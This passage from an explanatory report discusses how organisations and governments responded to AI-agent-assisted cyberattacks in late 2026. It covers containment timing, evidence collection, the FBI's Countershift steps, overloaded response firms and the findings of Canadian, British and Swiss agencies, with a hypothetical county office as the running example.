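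The team that needs an approver acts 45 minutes after the intruder gains privileged access. Most of the records are gone by then, and suspending the key doesn't protect the rest because the intruder is using the new account. The other two teams suspend the key before the agents find it. In all three cases the intruder is still on the portal server, so someone has to isolate the server and check what else was on it.

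The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If an approver had answered at once, the first team would have suspended the key at 02:35, with 15 minutes to spare. If the agents had found the key ten minutes after the alert, which is plausible given how fast they moved at the internet provider, the preapproved team would have been ten minutes late and only the automatic rule would have worked.

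Alder's real position is worse than either human team's. Nobody there is on call, so Dana wouldn't see the alert until she arrived at eight, more than four hours after the theft. An automatic rule for this one key is probably the best choice for an office like hers. If the alert is false, the worst likely result is that new permit applications reach the cloud a day late.

### Saving the evidence

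CISA advises organisations to practise collecting evidence quickly and to check that their methods work on all their main platforms. It lists four things to collect:

- **Memory captures** record what a computer is working on at that moment, including programs that an intruder may never have saved to its disk.
- **Disk images** are complete copies of a disk, which can include deleted files.
- Individual **files** are quicker to copy when there isn't time for a whole disk.
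- **Support bundles** are packages of logs and settings that devices such as firewalls produce for their makers' support staff.

Containment can destroy some of this evidence. Switching off Alder's portal server would stop the intruder but also erase the server's memory. Dana should instead disconnect the server from the network, leave it running and capture its memory before any shutdown. An automatic rule that restarts or rebuilds an infected server would also erase its memory.

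Collecting evidence before containment gives the intruder more time, so it rarely makes sense while agents are copying records. But without any evidence, Dana may never learn about the second administrator account, and the intruder could return the next night.

### The six steps of Countershift

In Countershift, the FBI matches six changes in how attackers work with one defensive action each. The official names, as Caputo lists them, are fairly vague, but the actions are more specific:

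1. "Defend at machine speed" means stopping very fast break-ins. Caputo describes this as using AI, but Constantin's account is mostly about preparation. Organisations decide who can act in an emergency, check after a warning that their protection covers every affected system, and cut off any account that attackers have taken over.
2. "Secure machine identities" covers the passwords and keys built into software. Staff should know what each one can reach and how to shut it off.
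3. "Secure the software you trust" deals with malicious code hidden in updates from trusted companies. Organisations should check updates before installing them and be ready to remove a harmful one.
4. "Secure and harness" AI means putting security controls on an organisation's own AI systems. Otto mentions the danger of connecting them to sensitive systems.
5. "Verify who gets access" is aimed at impostors who pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers, often with the help of AI. They try to obtain real accounts through remote hiring or account recovery.
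6. "Operate through disruption" means having workarounds so that services can continue during an attack. According to Otto, the campaign also considers outages that disable the recovery systems themselves.

The third step conflicts slightly with the advice to install urgent updates within days, because checks take time. The sixth step makes containment easier. If Alder can accept permit applications on paper for a week, Dana has less reason to delay closing the portal. Eichenbaum wants the government to run exercises that test whether operators can keep essential services going during a breach.

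### How victims report

In his video introducing the campaign, Leatherman asked anyone who suspects an intrusion to contact their local FBI field office or report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center at ic3.gov. Otto quotes him as saying, "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others." The FBI's cyber strategy also lists quick engagement after incidents and easier reporting among its objectives.

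Thomas told Zurier that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he hopes the fourth will hear about it in time to act and be told "what to do first and who to call".

Early reports also help investigators, because many ARTEX consoles disappear within days. If Dana waits two weeks to tell the FBI, the attacker's server may be gone. But reporting doesn't contain the intrusion, so she should suspend the key before she fills in the form.

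Some victims are reluctant to share what they know. Leatherman has said companies misunderstand how the FBI uses breach information, and that its purpose is to help victims. Stricter rules may be coming. In *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, Geller (2026) reported that CISA was finalising an incident-reporting regulation in September.

### Response firms turn victims away

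Many organisations plan to call a specialist firm after a break-in, but in October 2026 some of those firms could not take new customers. Guy Segal, the head of the Israeli company Sygnia, told Reuters that on 29 October alone his company turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms for a story carried by Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported sharp increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%. Greig's short summary describes these as increases over last year, but some firms compared October with the rest of 2026 instead.

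| Firm | What it counted in October | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold | No period given |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% | October 2025 |
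| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |

The firms counted different things, so the increases can't be averaged. Requests for help may also rise faster than breaches, because a victim that three firms turn away before a fourth accepts it could be counted four times.

The firms don't agree on how serious the surge was, either. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said lower-level intrusions were rising sharply but his company's number of "severe incidents" had stayed level. He was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos's count was flat, but its billable hours rose 23%, so its cases may have taken longer. Huntress's count was also flat, which is surprising because it found unauthorised sign-ins at many tenants after the ConnectWise attack. It may have counted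 them as far fewer incidents.

The survey is good evidence that many response firms were unusually busy in October, but weaker evidence about attack frameworks, because the firms' figures include all kinds of breaches. Attackers had capacity problems too. Segal said that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and asked it to wait.

So a phone number in a playbook isn't enough for Alder. Dana should ask a response firm now whether it would help the county if it called, and how soon it could start. A contract that reserves help would be safer, though a small permit office may struggle to pay for one.

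### CISA's capacity to help

CISA has also lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office, as Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. In September, its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to Smalley (2026) in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had promised in June to refill about 600 jobs, which would replace roughly 60% of the people who left, but not necessarily their experience.

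The budget is uncertain as well. Congress cut about $300 million instead of the $495 million that the administration had requested. The White House has since proposed roughly $2.49 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, $386 million less than in 2025, as McKay (2026) explains in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

In late August, CISA also ended six types of free security assessment that its regional staff had offered to critical infrastructure operators. The agency called the services redundant. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that many water utilities have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles security in his spare time. Such utilities can't easily replace a free assessment.

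Lewis also said CISA no longer functioned. That seems too strong, since the agency says it responded to numerous incidents involving the frameworks. But CISA hasn't published how many victims asked for help or how long they waited, so outsiders can't tell how well it is coping. In August, Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's ability to respond to threats. CISA has started a review of its own capabilities, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late October, in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, that the review would take a year.

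More staff at CISA wouldn't have saved Alder's records in the timeline, because nobody outside the county could have suspended the key by 02:50. Extra staff could have helped Dana find the second administrator account the next morning.

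## How other governments' findings and advice compare

In its alert, CISA refers readers to earlier warnings from Canada and the United Kingdom. Switzerland confirmed its first attacks with AI agents on 24 November, the same day as the British warning. Foreign agencies hear from different victims, so their findings are a useful check on what CISA and the FBI say. But the agencies also read the same company reports and sometimes help write each other's texts, so their agreement is the strongest evidence when each describes its own cases.

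### Canada's Cyber Centre

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), published on 25 October, is largely a response to Storm-0940's use of ARTEX, which Microsoft had described four days earlier. The Centre's 21 November advisory, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), contains more of Canada's own observations.

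The agency knew of continuing activity from servers running ARTEX that had targeted Canadian organisations in several sectors for several months. The FBI dates the first known ARTEX attacks to August, which fits this timing. The agency had not identified the attackers. It noted that such targeting "is not an indication of compromise". CISA didn't make this distinction between attempts and break-ins.

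The Cyber Centre also made its own count of the servers and other infrastructure behind such tools worldwide. About 46% was associated with ARTEX, 28% with CyberStrikeAI and 14% with PentAGI. ARTEX also led the count The Hacker News published in December, but by a much wider margin. The difference is hard to explain because the agency gave only percentages. It may have counted before ARTEX's rapid growth in November, or it may have counted only servers online at one time, which would leave out the many ARTEX consoles that had already disappeared.

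Canada warned about attacks using AI before most of the reports on ARTEX appeared. In September, it said that attackers were using AI to find and attack internet-accessible industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in factories and water plants. On 29 September, it issued a statement about suspicious activity on public websites, including the government's own. It suspected that AI agents were responsible for some of this activity.

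Most of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's advice matches CISA's, but three items in the October bulletin are not on CISA's list:

- Organisations should review the access they have given to third-party and shared cloud applications. This is the weakness that exposed ConnectWise's customers.
- They should keep tested backups offline or otherwise protected. At Alder County, that would help Dana rebuild a damaged server, though it wouldn't undo the theft of residents' records.
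- They should practise for incidents that unfold "within hours rather than days".

The agency also tells operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for a time when important systems, suppliers or communications are unavailable or can't be trusted.

### The attacks on Canada's government

On 30 November, the Canadian government disclosed that it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. The government warned that it might take some public web pages and services offline while it installed security patches.

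Attackers had already breached at least one system by then. Gillies (2026), in *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*, reports that the foreign ministry discovered the breach on Wednesday 25 November, in an online system for issuing export permits. The ministry shut the system down and restored it on Saturday. Markovic (2026), in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, identifies the system as NEXCOL. Percival (2026), in *Canada’s AI cyberattack warning*, notes that the foreign minister, Anita Anand, had told officials to contact the affected users, but the government didn't say who the attackers were or whether they had taken anything.

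A website may close for an evening so that staff can install a patch, even if no intruder has got in, so the warning about services going offline is easy to misread as a sign of more breaches. Announcing the closures beforehand gives the public an innocent explanation when a page doesn't load, although it could make a real attack harder for them to recognise.

The government did not name a framework. ARTEX is a plausible candidate, because the Cyber Centre had reported nine days earlier that servers running it were targeting Canadian organisations, but those servers may have been unrelated to NEXCOL.

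Britain made a similar disclosure on the same day. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools had enabled an attack on the government's welfare and pensions department, which forced some services offline the week before. Gillies also mentions an earlier AI-assisted attack on the European Commission. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that ARTEX was reportedly behind that attack.

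### The United Kingdom

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its warning in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some attacks caused downtime. Others gave the attackers a foothold from which AI agents or people could continue the attack, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

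The rise is a little surprising given what British officials had said three weeks earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts hadn't yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements may concern different things, since the earlier one was about flaws in software and many of the attacks in the blog post didn't need a newly discovered flaw. Victims may also have been slow to report attacks from September and October.

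The NCSC saw attackers exploit weaknesses similar to those in the FBI's flash. They include passwords and keys that developers accidentally left in stored code, default passwords, services that require no login, and badly protected APIs. The British list also includes mistakes in "infrastructure-as-code", the files that software uses to set up servers automatically. One mistake in such a file can reappear on every server the software creates.

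The NCSC recommends fixing these weaknesses and also setting rate limits, which cap how many requests an account, API token or logged-in session can make in a given period. CISA's alert doesn't mention rate limits. If Alder's portal allowed each session to open thirty permits an hour, few residents would notice, but an agent trying to copy every record would need much longer. An attacker could still get around the limit by spreading the requests over many sessions.

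The NCSC was more confident than CISA about ordinary defences. It wrote, as quoted by Martin, that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen". That's plausible for default passwords and forgotten keys. But the claim covers only the cases the agency knows of, which may be skewed towards preventable attacks if organisations with weak security are the most likely to need its help.

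### Switzerland's changing numbers

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first reports of attacks on Swiss organisations in which an AI agent had assisted in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on 24 November. The victims included operators of critical infrastructure. All the attacks the agency knew of had succeeded, and it expected more attacks that were both fast and successful.

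Four days later, the success rate had fallen from 100% to four in five, according to YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026), which cited an interview with the agency's director on SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster. By 2 December, the agency had confirmed attacks on ten institutions, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026).

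| Date | Attacks known | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | No number, in at least two sectors | All | Swiss NCSC |
| 28 November | Five | Four | YAC News |
| 2 December | Ten institutions in four sectors | Three | Netzwoche |

The falling success rate probably has a lot to do with breached organisations reporting first. An organisation that finds an intruder calls for help, while one that blocked the attack may not know there was anything to report. Once the warning was in the news, more organisations had a reason to check their logs and tell the agency about failed attempts.

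This explains why the rate fell from 80% to 30%, but not why the number of successful attacks fell from four to three. The agency may have reclassified a case or adopted a stricter definition of success. One of the news reports may also be wrong. The director had said that three attacks hit critical infrastructure, and a reporter could have confused that figure with the number of breaches.

In one of the successful attacks, the intruders took data on about 8,000 users of a Swiss university. Three in ten is the better figure to quote because it is the latest and includes more failures, but ten cases are too few to estimate anyone's chance of a breach.

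### Familiar methods, in different words

The British and Canadian agencies agree with CISA that the attacks use known methods. Britain's NCSC wrote that none of the exploited weaknesses are "new or novel", but Cairn's agents found a zero-day at a university in East Asia. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had already said the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

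Canada's wording is less consistent. In its October bulletin, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that Storm-0940's activities pointed to "a fundamental evolution of malign techniques", but a few paragraphs later it wrote of the group's methods that "None of these techniques are new". It most likely meant that each step was old but the ability to link the steps and repeat them across many targets was new.

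The Swiss agency called its cases "a shift in the cyber threat landscape". This need not contradict CISA, because old methods can change the threat if far more organisations face them. A later British post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is about the progress of AI models and doesn't contradict CISA's view of the weaknesses either.

The agencies differ more sharply over what the frameworks add to an attacker's abilities. The NCSC said the tools that AI agents use give attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The FBI said ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. Both can be true, because anyone can download a scanner, but interpreting its results takes expertise. Canada is more cautious than the FBI, writing that the continued development of these tools shows how AI "could" further reduce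 the expertise attackers need.

### People or software

The FBI is the only one of these agencies to say that core containment actions should run automatically. Canada advises organisations to "decide in advance who can isolate an account, application, network or service", which is nearly the same as CISA's request for authorised people and preapproved actions. Canada also warned that organisations may soon have to make some decisions within minutes, which could support automation, but the agency didn't draw that conclusion.

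Martin reports that David Chismon, who co-wrote the British NCSC's post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous AI-powered defences weren't yet mature enough to rely on.

Chismon's warning is compatible with the FBI's advice. A rule that suspends Alder's nightly key after a particular alert doesn't need AI, and Dana can test it on a quiet afternoon. An AI system that chooses which servers to disconnect is much harder to test. The NCSC's own rate limits are also automatic, although they slow an intruder down rather than remove one.

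### How much each government disclosed

| Who | Number of incidents | Named victim | Other useful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's alert | "Numerous" | None | Three groups of victims |
| FBI's December announcement | None | None | 102 IP addresses and signs of ARTEX |
| Canadian government | None | The export-permit system | Dates of discovery and recovery |
| British government | "A marked rise" | The welfare and pensions department | Types of weakness exploited |
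| Swiss agency | Ten | None; one was a university | Failed as well as successful attacks |

The Swiss numbers are small and inconsistent, but they are the only ones here that can be used to estimate a success rate, even roughly. They also suggest that CISA could publish more without exposing anyone, since a sentence such as "attackers got into three of ten organisations" doesn't identify a victim or give an intruder much information.

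The FBI's details are more useful to someone searching logs, while the cases Canada and Britain name mostly help people who use the affected services. Political pressure may explain some of the difference, because a government can hardly keep quiet about an attack that takes down pension services but can often say nothing about a breach that interrupts no public service.

### Which findings are independent

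The Swiss cases, the Canadian breach and the incidents reported to the NCSC provide evidence from outside the United States for CISA's statement that attackers use AI agents against governments and critical infrastructure. They are weaker evidence for the role of any one framework, because the Canadian and British governments mentioned AI tools but named no framework when they disclosed the attacks on their own systems.

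The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also produced its own infrastructure count, but it acknowledges that its account of Storm-0940 comes from Microsoft. The under-three-hours figure comes from the same campaign, so Greig was probably wrong to present it as something Canadian officials had seen in incidents they handled.

The same caution applies to the Canadian agency's statement that people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the attacks. The agency first said this in the October bulletin, next to the account of Storm-0940, and repeated it almost word for word in November. The statement may well be right, but the repetition doesn't show that the agency had checked it against new Canadian cases.

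The close match between Canada's advice and CISA's is also less impressive because the Cyber Centre contributed to CISA's alert. The two agencies therefore didn't arrive at all of their recommendations independently.
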